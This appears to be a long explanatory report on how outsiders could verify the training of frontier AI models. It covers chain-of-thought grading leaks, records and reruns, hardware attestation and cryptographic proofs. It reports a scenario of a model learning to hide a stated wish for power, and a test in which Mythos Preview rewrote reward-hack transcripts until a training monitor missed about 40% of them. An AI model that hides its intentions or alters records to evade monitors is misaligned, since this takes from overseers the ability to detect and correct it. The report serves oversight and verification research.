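OpenAI then argued that the breach had probably done little harm. It compared graders that could read the chain of thought with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in the score, but it did not do the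 same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the underlying suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Outsiders can reproduce some of these measurements because OpenAI has released data and reference code, but some evaluations rely on private data.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. The reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence ruled out a large effect on either the grader or the general readability of the reasoning, but a small, specific effect remained possible.

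Part of the difficulty was that the grader comparison was imprecise. Graders that saw the chain of thought agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If those two disagreed 3% of the time, a 1% effect from the chain of thought would be too small to notice. Redwood Research asked for a more informative number, the average difference in reward with and without the chain of thought divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training.

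The reviewer also described a scenario that would fit all the published evidence. In it, the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this general kind at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought the specific scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

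### Why the scale of training mattered

In this scenario, the penalty would affect 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) Whether this is enough to change a model depends on how many trajectories there were. Redwood Research suggests that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalty would affect 150 million of them. If the chain of thought swayed the grader in 1% of the cases it scored, rather than 0.1%, the penalty would affect 1.5 billion.

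The review assumes that weak pressure accumulates in proportion to its strength. If the chain of thought accounts for 1/10,000 of the variation in rewards, measured in standard deviations, training on N trajectories should change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories where the chain of thought accounts for all of it. Weak pressure in a very large run could therefore add up to more than the total pressure applied in most published experiments. OpenAI knew the size of its run but withheld it as commercially sensitive, and Redwood Research considered the size the most important fact missing from the post.

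As a partial substitute for confidential figures, OpenAI described experiments in which deliberately grading the chain of thought had failed to change several properties of the reasoning. It said that all but one of these experiments had involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties tested, such as whether the reasoning sounds more confident. It was less convinced about rare admissions of bad intentions, which might respond to training at a different speed. A developer can therefore make a useful comparison without publishing the underlying figures, but readers still have to trust it.

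Redwood Research set out three ways to treat facts that a developer does not disclose, and its reviewer applied each to OpenAI's post. The reviewer found the post very reasonable if the missing facts were assumed to support OpenAI's conclusion. It looked somewhat weaker if readers ignored undefended claims and relied only on the evidence provided. The reviewer called it "absolutely not convincing" if readers assumed that OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to reassure people.

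The verifier's choice depends on the kind of developer it is inspecting. It may be enough to assume the best of a developer that has made an honest mistake and is asking for help. A developer that cuts corners should get no credit for unsupported claims. If the verifier has to allow for deliberate concealment, only the third approach is safe, and few voluntary disclosures would pass. This standard need not require publication, however. After the reviewer complained that crucial information was missing, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions, and a reviewer with a formal right of access could have asked for more.

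OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, shows how little an outsider can infer from general assurances or test scores. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas where the company improved alignment. This describes the quality of the grading but not what the graders received. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought.

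That decrease could have happened even if graders had no access to the reasoning. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a model fine-tuned on an earlier model's outputs may inherit its habits. To confirm that OpenAI's graders no longer receive the chain of thought, an outsider would need the results of the company's detection system, a list of the training runs it covered, and a measure of how often it misses leaks planted as a test.

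### When the developer's own records mislead it

OpenAI and Anthropic trained and released models before they discovered these errors, so either could have signed a false declaration in good faith. Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that no one was responsible for checking them all. The same teams would have to apply any limit on episode length or reward type, so a manager's honest belief that everyone had followed it would be weak evidence.

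Errors can also occur in less obvious fields, such as token weights. Mowshowitz describes a dataset that Anthropic meant to use to teach a model to report bad behaviour that the developers had written into the start of a transcript. The token weights should have excluded the bad behaviour from training, but a bug gave every turn attributed to the model a weight of 1, so the model learned to misbehave as well as to report it. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from an earlier point for the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Someone who read the transcripts but not the weights could easily have missed the problem.

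A clean log may also mean that the logging has stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a filter failure that lasted eleven months. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* attributes it to a setting that disabled both the blocking of dangerous content and the record of what the filter would have flagged. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could scan them later with a newer model. A verifier therefore has good reason to ask for raw grader inputs instead of a list of alerts. Storage should not be an obstacle, since ten trillion tokens of text would take up only about 40 terabytes at about four bytes per token.

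### Records that the developer can change

A developer that intends to hide a breach can alter or withhold records that only it controls. An inspector would probably use software to search the remaining records, since no team could read billions of words. Anthropic has tested how well such software works on altered transcripts. It ran a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks (ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended), and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems.

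Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts that the monitor had reliably caught. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model brought about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hostile for its own purposes, because it does not train its models against the monitor. An inspector facing a dishonest developer could not dismiss the test as easily, and would have good reason to keep its search tools private.

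A developer that forged its training records would have to make them consistent with one another. This helps a verifier detect forgery only if the verifier can recompute part of the run, and if the developer submitted a cryptographic fingerprint of the records (a commitment) before it knew which parts would be checked. Even then, the records would not reveal a run that the developer had never logged or declared.

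## Checking a training record by recomputing parts of it

A verifier can test whether training records agree with one another by repeating some of the training. If the records contain a checkpoint, the rollouts and rewards that followed it, and the next checkpoint, the verifier can redo the weight updates from the first checkpoint and see whether they produce the second. Repeating every run in full would cost too much. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing so would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. In practical schemes, the verifier therefore repeats only a small sample, without letting the developer know in advance which parts it will choose.

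### From commitment to comparison

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's training run has 20,000 weight updates and the developer saves a checkpoint after every 20, dividing the run into 1,000 segments. For each segment, the developer keeps the weights at the start and end, the training data in order, the random seeds, and the optimiser state (running averages that the training program uses to scale each update). These files, together with the code and settings, make up the training transcript.

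The developer then commits to the files before anyone has chosen what to check. A hash function turns each file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. The developer repeatedly hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, which is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree. The verifier learns nothing about the files from the root but can use it later to detect any change to them. To prove that a particular segment was among the 1,000, the developer reveals only about ten other fingerprints, one per level of the tree.

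*SciCheck* (2026) requires the developer to commit to a new root at the end of every epoch (a pass through the training data). It then selects segments using a random number that did not exist at the time of the commitment, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a public blockchain. For each selected segment, the verifier checks the files against the root, loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the updates with the recorded data, and measures how far the result is from the recorded end weights.

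The two sets of weights rarely match exactly because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. The verifier therefore accepts a record if each step comes close enough. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition as

d( θᵢ₊₁ , g(θᵢ, xᵢ) ) ≤ ε

where θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ are successive checkpoints, xᵢ is the data used between them, g is the training rule, d is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. Choi and colleagues scale the gap by how far the weights moved, since a gap that is trivial in a long segment could be large in a short one. If W₀ and W₁ are the recorded checkpoints and Ŵ is the verifier's result, their reproduction error is

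‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½( ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖ )

If both versions moved 10 units from the start and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. A looser tolerance lets more false records through, and a tighter one rejects more honest developers.

Few developers would hand their weights and data to a verifier. Shavit suggests that the developer and verifier agree on a trusted cluster, a set of chips with no outside connection. The developer first provides only hashes of the files, and later brings the files into the cluster for the rerun. The verifier learns whether the hashes matched and whether the rerun succeeded, and can run agreed programs inside the cluster to test the files against the rule.

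Storage is another burden, since each checkpoint may take up terabytes. *SciCheck* lets the developer delete every segment the verifier did not select, so the developer never stores more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the selected segments. But a verifier who received a tip a year later could not rerun the deleted segments. For a rule on rewards, a sensible compromise would be to delete most checkpoints but keep all the rollouts and grader inputs, which are much smaller.

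### What researchers have tested

The idea of rerunning selected segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), whose experiments used image classifiers far smaller than today's language models. In each epoch, its verifier reruns the segments where the weights changed most, rather than a random selection. Choosing segments this way makes less sense for checking a rule on rewards, because a forbidden reward need not change the weights unusually much.

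Choi and colleagues worked with language models: GPT-2 Small, and two models from the Pythia family with 70 million and 1 billion parameters (weights). They kept reruns for suspicious segments and added a cheaper test that a verifier can apply to every segment. A model that has just trained on a piece of text predicts it better than comparable text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure the advantage as

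M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error, d is a piece of training text and W is a checkpoint. If the transcript is genuine, M should on average peak at the checkpoint immediately after the segment that supposedly contained d. The peak was clearer in the larger Pythia model than in the smaller one. The test needs only a small sample of the data, and the methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computing cost of the original run.

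Choi and colleagues focus on false transcripts that differ substantially from the true one, because they accept that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss one that differs in only a few pieces of data. Their test could therefore miss a single forbidden environment. It would also need to be adapted for reinforcement learning, where the model already assigns high probability to its own rollouts and training lowers the probability of the failed ones.

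Shavit proposes a scheme but reports no experiments. To link transcripts to the chips, each chip would save hashes of the weights in its memory at random moments, and the developer would have to supply a training transcript that leads to the weights behind each hash. Because the developer commits to the transcript without knowing how the verifier will test it, the verifier can build up a collection of secret tests, much as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret.

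Published attacks have defeated some of these proofs, and researchers have proposed repairs.

### How many segments to check

If a developer has misdeclared a share f of the segments and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

because each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment. The affected grader at OpenAI scored 1.5% of one model's rollouts. If a developer misdeclared the same share of segments, about 200 checks would give a 95% chance of finding one.

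| Share misdeclared | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 56 |
| 1.5% | 200 | 305 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |

These numbers do not depend on the length of the run, provided that it has many more segments than the verifier checks. However, the checks repeat a smaller share of the training if the developer divides the run more finely. With 1,000 segments, 200 checks would repeat 20% of the training. With 20,000 segments of one update each, they would repeat only 1%, but the developer would have to save 20 times as many checkpoints. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

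The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises a violation in any segment that contains one, but rerunning the segment often won't reveal it. If OpenAI's logs were accurate, a verifier who reran the affected segments would have obtained the recorded weights, because the leak was part of the training that the logs described. The verifier therefore needs a second test of whether the recorded training in each segment broke the rule, such as recomputing credit with a changed final result. If this test recognises only a share q of violations, the probability of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − qf)ᵏ. At a misdeclared share of 1.5%, a test that catches half of the violations would need about 400 checks instead of 200.

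The number of segments a verifier needs to open also depends on how a breach is spread through the run. Suppose 1.5% of the rollouts in every segment come from an environment with long episodes and an outcome grader. A segment with 10,000 rollouts would contain about 150 of them, so a verifier who classified every rollout in it would need to open only that segment. If the developer had recorded false rewards for those 150 rollouts, the effect on the weights might be smaller than the tolerance, and the verifier would have to check the scores separately.

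*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find even one false step. Two parties carry out the whole computation and compare their results. If the results differ, they compare their states at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons isolate the first disputed step, and a referee repeats only that one. A system called Verde applies this procedure to training. The referee does little computation, but someone independent of the developer still has to repeat the entire run.

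### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of these schemes work best when the training data exist before training starts. Choi and colleagues, for example, derive the random seed from the dataset, which fixes the order of the data before the run begins. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their data at the start, but says it is "not obvious" how to extend this to online reinforcement learning. In the bug-fixing run, the rollouts for update 500 come from a model that has gone through nearly 500 updates, so the developer cannot commit to them at the start. The developer could instead commit to each batch of rollouts and rewards before training on it.

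The verifier then has to confirm three things about each batch: that the declared model generated the rollouts, that the declared grader produced their scores, and that training on these rollouts and scores produces the next checkpoint. Rerunning the weight updates checks only the third.

Asking the model to write the rollouts again would be a poor test, because the new rollouts can differ from the recorded ones even if nobody cheated. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips that work in parallel do not always add in the same order. These differences usually stay small over a short segment of weight updates. But while a model is writing, a tiny difference can change which token it picks. The agent may then open a different file, which changes the rest of the episode.

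Allen and colleagues review several remedies. Verde's software library, RepOps, fixes the order of operations so that different types of chip produce identical results. Another method calculates in higher precision, rounds the intermediate results, and logs selected rounding decisions for the verifier to copy. Both require the developer to change how it trains. A system called TAO works with the usual software and accepts any result within limits measured for each operation, but it is designed for running finished models, which is easier to verify than training.

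Large training systems often use asynchronous workers, machines that generate rollouts while the weights are being updated elsewhere. An episode of 200 actions may start at update 500 and finish at update 504. If the worker received new weights midway, several versions of the model generated parts of the same rollout. The transcript therefore has to identify which version generated each part, and the developer has to keep those checkpoints until the verifier has chosen its sample. The developer also has to log the order in which rollouts arrived, because that order depends on timing and can't be reproduced from a random seed.

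Some environments depend on things that change, such as a web page or a software package that the agent downloads. The verifier can feed the environment's recorded responses back to the model, but must then trust that those responses are genuine. For a self-contained task such as fixing a bug, the developer can save a copy of the files and let the verifier rerun the tests. The verifier could not repeat a task on live websites in Shavit's trusted cluster, which has no outside connection.

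If a model grades the rollouts, the grading may also be random, so the same rollout can get different scores on different occasions. A logged seed lets the verifier repeat the grader's random choices, apart from the effects of rounding. Without a seed, a single disagreement proves little, because a grader that passes a rollout 70% of the time will fail it the other 30%. The verifier could instead compare average scores over many rollouts. For 1,000 rollouts that each have a 70% chance of passing, the logged pass rate and the verifier's would rarely differ by more than about four percentage points by chance. A larger gap would need an explanation, but a smaller one could still hide some false scores.

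### Checking rollouts from untrusted machines

Engineers have already built a system that checks which model generated the rollouts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on outside contributors' computers. The organisers could not assume that these computers ran the right model, since a contributor might save money by running a cheaper one. Validators spot-checked the contributors' rollouts at random, examining the computation, how the model had sampled its tokens, and whether the submitted data made sense.

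The computation check uses a method from *TOPLOC* (2025). While the model generates text, the worker stores a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token. The validator feeds the finished text through the declared model and compares fingerprints. This is much faster than generating the text again, because the validator can process many tokens at once. In *TOPLOC*'s tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, and it tolerated differences between chips. The fingerprints take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens. For the ten trillion tokens that Redwood Research suggested for OpenAI's run, that would be about 80 terabytes, roughly twice the size of the text.

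*INTELLECT-2* describes how organisers check their workers, but a regulator would have to check the organisers, who run the training program and decide how it uses the rewards. Confirming that a rollout is authentic shows which model wrote the text and from which prompt. It also gives a reliable count of the actions, which a rule on episode length needs. It does not show whether the reward depended on the final test result, how far back the training program assigned credit, or whether a value estimate extended the horizon past the end of the rollout. A developer could therefore pass all these checks while rewarding 200-action episodes only for their outcome.

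Verifiers might learn more by applying the same tools to graders. If the grader is an ordinary test program, a verifier can rerun it on the saved files with little compute. If the grader is a language model, the worker could store *TOPLOC* fingerprints while the grader writes its judgement. A verifier could then confirm which grader was used and exactly what it read, including whether the prompt contained the test results. The verifier would still have to check separately how the developer trained that grader.

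### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove cryptographically that a calculation gave the stated result without revealing the private data used in it. The verifier does not have to repeat the calculation or see the weights, so this would remove the need for a trusted cluster. However, producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation.

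*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the reported proving times of several such systems. Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove a single training update of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 20,000 updates one after another would take about 200 days. The larger Pythia model in Choi and colleagues' experiments is a hundred times the size of that classifier. ZKAudit took 328 seconds per update for a classifier with 3.5 million parameters.

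*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by restricting what the developer trains. The system covers LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the settings. For each update, the developer then proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the optimiser followed the declared rule. When the researchers changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the proof failed.

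With examples of 2,048 tokens, a server with several large GPUs took 16.8 seconds to produce each proof for the smaller of two matrix sizes and 31.2 seconds for the larger. At 16.8 seconds each, proving 10,000 updates one after another would take about 47 hours. The system combined 10,000 proofs into one in about nine minutes, and the final proof took less than a fifth of a second to check. The fixed-precision arithmetic that the proofs require raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

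Such a proof works for supervised fine-tuning because the examples exist before training starts. Akgül and colleagues suggest extending it to preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but that data can also exist in advance. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to prove that the model wrote each rollout and that the grader gave each score. Long episodes, which a rule on outcome rewards is meant to cover, would take even longer to prove. Doubling the length of the examples to 4,096 tokens increased the proving time from 16.8 to 40 seconds. If each further doubling increased the time by the same factor, an update on text of about 65,000 tokens would take around 21 minutes to prove.

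Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving a property of the finished checkpoint instead of the training that produced it. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as the model's prediction error. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot tune the model to that text. The developer then proves what the committed model scored. The proof covers one evaluation, so the computation it requires does not grow with the length of training.

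| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training update | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training update | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning update | Small matrices added to a language model | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
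| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

Liang and colleagues estimated these figures by timing the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and adding up the results for each model's dimensions.

Even a complete proof of this kind would reveal little about reward type. One developer might reward an agent for passing tests after 200 actions, and another might reward each action according to whether an overseer approved of it. If both agents scored the same on the auditor's tasks, their proofs would certify the same result. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. The method would be more useful if researchers found a test of the finished model that revealed how its developer had rewarded it. The developer could then prove the test's result without exposing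 the weights.

A proof that doesn't reveal the model's weights might also help with checking grader models. An auditor could choose two versions of a rollout that differ only in whether the tests passed, and ask the developer to prove how likely the committed grader was to approve each. A large difference would show that the grader responds to outcomes. The auditor would still need the training transcript to show that the developer had used this grader in the run.

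Allen and colleagues conclude that current methods for verifying training fall far short of what state-of-the-art models would require. For now, an outsider with access to the records would learn more from rerunning selected segments and testing the graders used in them than from waiting for a proof of the entire run.

### Runs outside the transcript

Recomputation can support the correctness of a declaration and close gaps in a model's history. Shavit would require every run to begin with random weights generated from a short, known seed, so that a developer could not present the end of one run as a fresh start. Reinforcement learning usually begins with a pretrained model, so the developer would need a transcript for each earlier stage, ending at the exact checkpoint where the next stage begins. An unbroken series would leave little room for undeclared updates to that model.

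But a verifier could rerun 200 segments of run 14 and match every one without learning whether there had been a run 15.

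## Having the hardware attest to a training run

A verifier who reruns segments of a training run is testing records that the developer produced. Some chips can also produce evidence during the run by signing a statement, called an attestation, about the software loaded on them. A verifier can check the attestation remotely, without repeating the work.

### How remote attestation works

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that even the host machine's operating system cannot read or alter what runs inside. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, mainly to customers who want to run private models on rented machines. A check proceeds roughly as follows:

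1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a random number that nobody has used before, so that an old report cannot pass for a new one.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a private key. NVIDIA fuses this key into each GPU at manufacture and never exposes it to software, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.
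4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with an approved value. If they match, it may release a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

The fields in the GPU's own report, listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, cover the driver and firmware, not the training program. Evidence about the program has to come from the CPU, which measures the virtual machine at launch. The check typically happens only once, at startup, so code or settings the developer loads later need a separate measurement. In *EnclaveX* (2026), for example, a module in the guest operating system hashes each machine-learning application at runtime, and the hardware attests to that operating system.

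### What current chips support

NVIDIA offers confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. On Blackwell machines, one protected environment can cover up to eight GPUs and encrypt the links between them. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It was entering volume production in mid-2026, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026).

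Large training runs need far more chips than that. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs (cited in Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). That would be 2,048 eight-GPU machines or about 228 72-GPU racks. Each machine or rack would have its own attestation, and the verifier would have to confirm that they all belonged to the same run.

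Confidential mode also slows traffic between machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that it stops network cards from exchanging data directly with GPU memory. Data must pass through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Reinforcement learning repeatedly sends new weights to the rollout servers, the machines that run the model during episodes. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are about 810 GB, so sending them through one such path would take at least 80 seconds, or about 10 seconds if eight GPUs shared the work. The TDISP standard would bring network cards inside the protected boundary, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

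NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) announced a talk on a solution for multiple machines. Their summary lists remaining difficulties, including attesting to dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, and gaps in the standards for deciding what to accept. Developers also mix chips from different companies. The personal essay *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, although Anthropic trains on them as well as on Amazon's and NVIDIA's chips.

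### One attested run

For the bug-fixing agent, the hardware would have to measure at least the following:

| Part of the run | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Rollout servers | The software that runs the model, the sampling settings, and the checkpoint used for each action |
| Environments | The starting files, tests and tools, and the limit on actions |
| Grader | Its code or weights, its prompt, and the program that assembles its input |
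| Trainer | The update program, discount factor, filters, token weights and starting checkpoint |
| Links | The sender of each message, and the firmware of network cards and switches |

At startup, each part of the training system attests and receives a signing key that only its measured software can use. A rollout server loads checkpoint 500 and signs each action along with the checkpoint's hash. The environment applies the action to the files and signs the result. When the agent stops after 40 actions, the environment runs the tests, and the grader signs a record of its exact input and score. The trainer checks every signature, calculates the credit for each action, updates the weights and signs the hash of checkpoint 501. A verifier could then trace any reward to the weights it changed.

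The messages between machines also need to be signed. Otherwise, every machine could attest correctly while the trainer learned from data that came from somewhere else. Some of the hardware for this exists, since NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network cards and switches, but that attestation only establishes which firmware those devices run. The developer would still have to add signatures to the messages.

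*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a working prototype for a simpler case. AICert uses a security chip found on most server motherboards to link the code and data used for fine-tuning to the resulting weights. No third party had audited it, and it did not cover training from scratch.

Protected hardware can check a training run without performing all of it. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), fine-tuning runs at full speed on ordinary accelerators, and protected CPUs recompute parts of it afterwards. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) addresses a privacy rule. In its method, a protected CPU holds the model state and the checking program, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU, and spot-checks the results.

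A similar division would work for a rule on rewards, because the parts that determine reward type need relatively little computing power. A test suite and the code that assigns credit could run on protected CPUs, and many grader models would probably fit on a protected eight-GPU machine. Poor support for runs across thousands of chips would then mainly affect the trainer, and a verifier can check the trainer's updates by rerunning segments of training.

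### What a signature leaves open

An attestation identifies a program by its hash, which doesn't describe what the program does. A signature may show that a particular grader scored the rollouts, but someone still has to read the grader's source code to learn that it returns 1 when the tests pass. The verifier must also compile that code and confirm that the result has the attested hash. NVIDIA similarly warns customers concerned with compliance that its technology "does not certify a workload by itself".

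A grader that only runs tests might be fifty lines long and take minutes to read. To find out how far back training assigns credit, the verifier must also read the trainer and the filters. The amount of reading grows with the number of environments. If a developer had 147 environments, each with its own grader, and revised every grader twice, the verifier would have 441 versions to read.

The developer could reduce this work by routing all grading through one small program. It could end every episode at 50 actions, withhold test results from the graders and prevent later rewards from affecting the credit for earlier actions. The verifier would read the program once, and the attestations would show that every reward had passed through it. These checks would not show whether a grader model had learned its scores from the results of earlier episodes.

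If the grader is a neural network, the hardware can attest to the hash of its weights, but nobody can tell by inspecting billions of numbers whether it favours rollouts that passed the tests. The verifier could instead ask for an attested record of the grader's own training, or test the grader's behaviour. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites systems that use protected hardware to certify a model's scores for performance, fairness or safety, with much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. A verifier could use such a system to compare a grader's scores for passing and failing versions of a rollout, but this would cover only the rollouts the verifier thought to try.

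If the grader is another company's model, accessed over the internet, the developer's hardware can sign the question it sent and the answer it received, but it cannot measure the model that produced the answer. The other company might also replace that model during the run. For the verifier to check the grader, that company would have to attest to its own servers and give the verifier access to its model's training history.

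### Committing to a specification before the run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose evidence that depends less on secure chips. Before training, the developer publishes a hash covering the dataset, the initial weights and a machine-readable training specification that describes one complete step. During the run, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results from every layer at every step.

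Because the developer produces all these fingerprints, they could be consistent with one another and still describe training that never happened. For an independent record, the auditor installs taps, passive devices that copy and hash the traffic on the cables between machines. The auditor then picks a training step and asks the developer to prove that the committed specification, data and weights produce both the published fingerprints and the observed traffic. The developer reruns the step and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the specification private.

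To check a large matrix calculation, the auditor samples 4,605 of its entries at random. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰.

The developer can also commit in advance to a limit, such as a maximum amount of computation or a ban on reinforcement learning. For a numerical limit, each step's proof updates a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this works for any declared quantity that never decreases. The length of the longest episode so far is such a quantity, so an extended version might enforce a limit of 50 actions per episode. A running total cannot show whether a reward depends on the final result.

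The scheme exists only as a design. In mid-2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They expect the scheme to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips would have to perform their calculations in a fixed order. The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

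The proposal lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights) for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. A fundamental obstacle to producing one would force a redesign. The taps also miss traffic between GPUs in the same machine, and NVIDIA's communication software has no stable public format for matching the traffic on a cable to a particular calculation.

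Reinforcement learning is also an open problem. The developer would have to commit to random seeds, prove that the committed model wrote each rollout, and include the reward rule in the specification. If the grader were a trained model, its own training would need a separate commitment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with rewards that a fixed rule can calculate, such as whether code passes its tests. This order is awkward for a ban on outcome rewards, because the ban restricts the rewards that are easiest to verify and permits approval from an overseer model, which would be harder to verify.

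### Building the rule into the hardware

Chips could also enforce limits themselves. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors its instructions and data transfers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares this design with two alternatives. One spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables essential functions when a licensed allowance of computation runs out. Together they would occupy less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100. The other adapts the performance counters already in GPUs. It is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner.

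These enforcement mechanisms also exist only as designs. Ansari found no working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years for wide deployment. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. Nobody has published how much a guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its communication.

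These mechanisms mostly count or cap computation, which doesn't reveal the type of reward. A guarantee processor might block any training program that a regulator had not approved, but the regulator would still have to read the program to identify the reward.

Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres, together with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and can use for private computations. They judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

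### Owners, chip makers, secrets and cost

Confidential computing normally protects a customer's software from whoever owns the machine, but a verifier needs protection from the developer, who is the customer and may also be the owner. NVIDIA's bare-metal option lets AI developers operate and verify the protected environment themselves and excludes only the infrastructure provider. A developer who owns the chips can also examine them in private for months. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure hardware, so a valid signature is strong evidence but not proof.

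Ansari replies that the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, a standard he compares to IAEA verification. The risk of an inspector finding a damaged enclosure may be enough to deter a covert adversary. Rented chips offer some extra protection, because the cloud company would control physical access and have to take part in any tampering. Neither safeguard covers chips outside the attested cluster.

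A domestic regulator might accept having to trust the chip maker, but a rival government probably would not. NVIDIA installs the keys, publishes the approved values and runs the service that checks evidence against them. Its certificates also lead back to its own authority, as NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* explains. Intel runs an independent service, but the GPU evidence still has to match NVIDIA's reference values. Taps owned by the auditor would not rely on NVIDIA's keys. Open chip designs would let each side inspect the hardware, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to take even longer because countries would first have to agree on a design.

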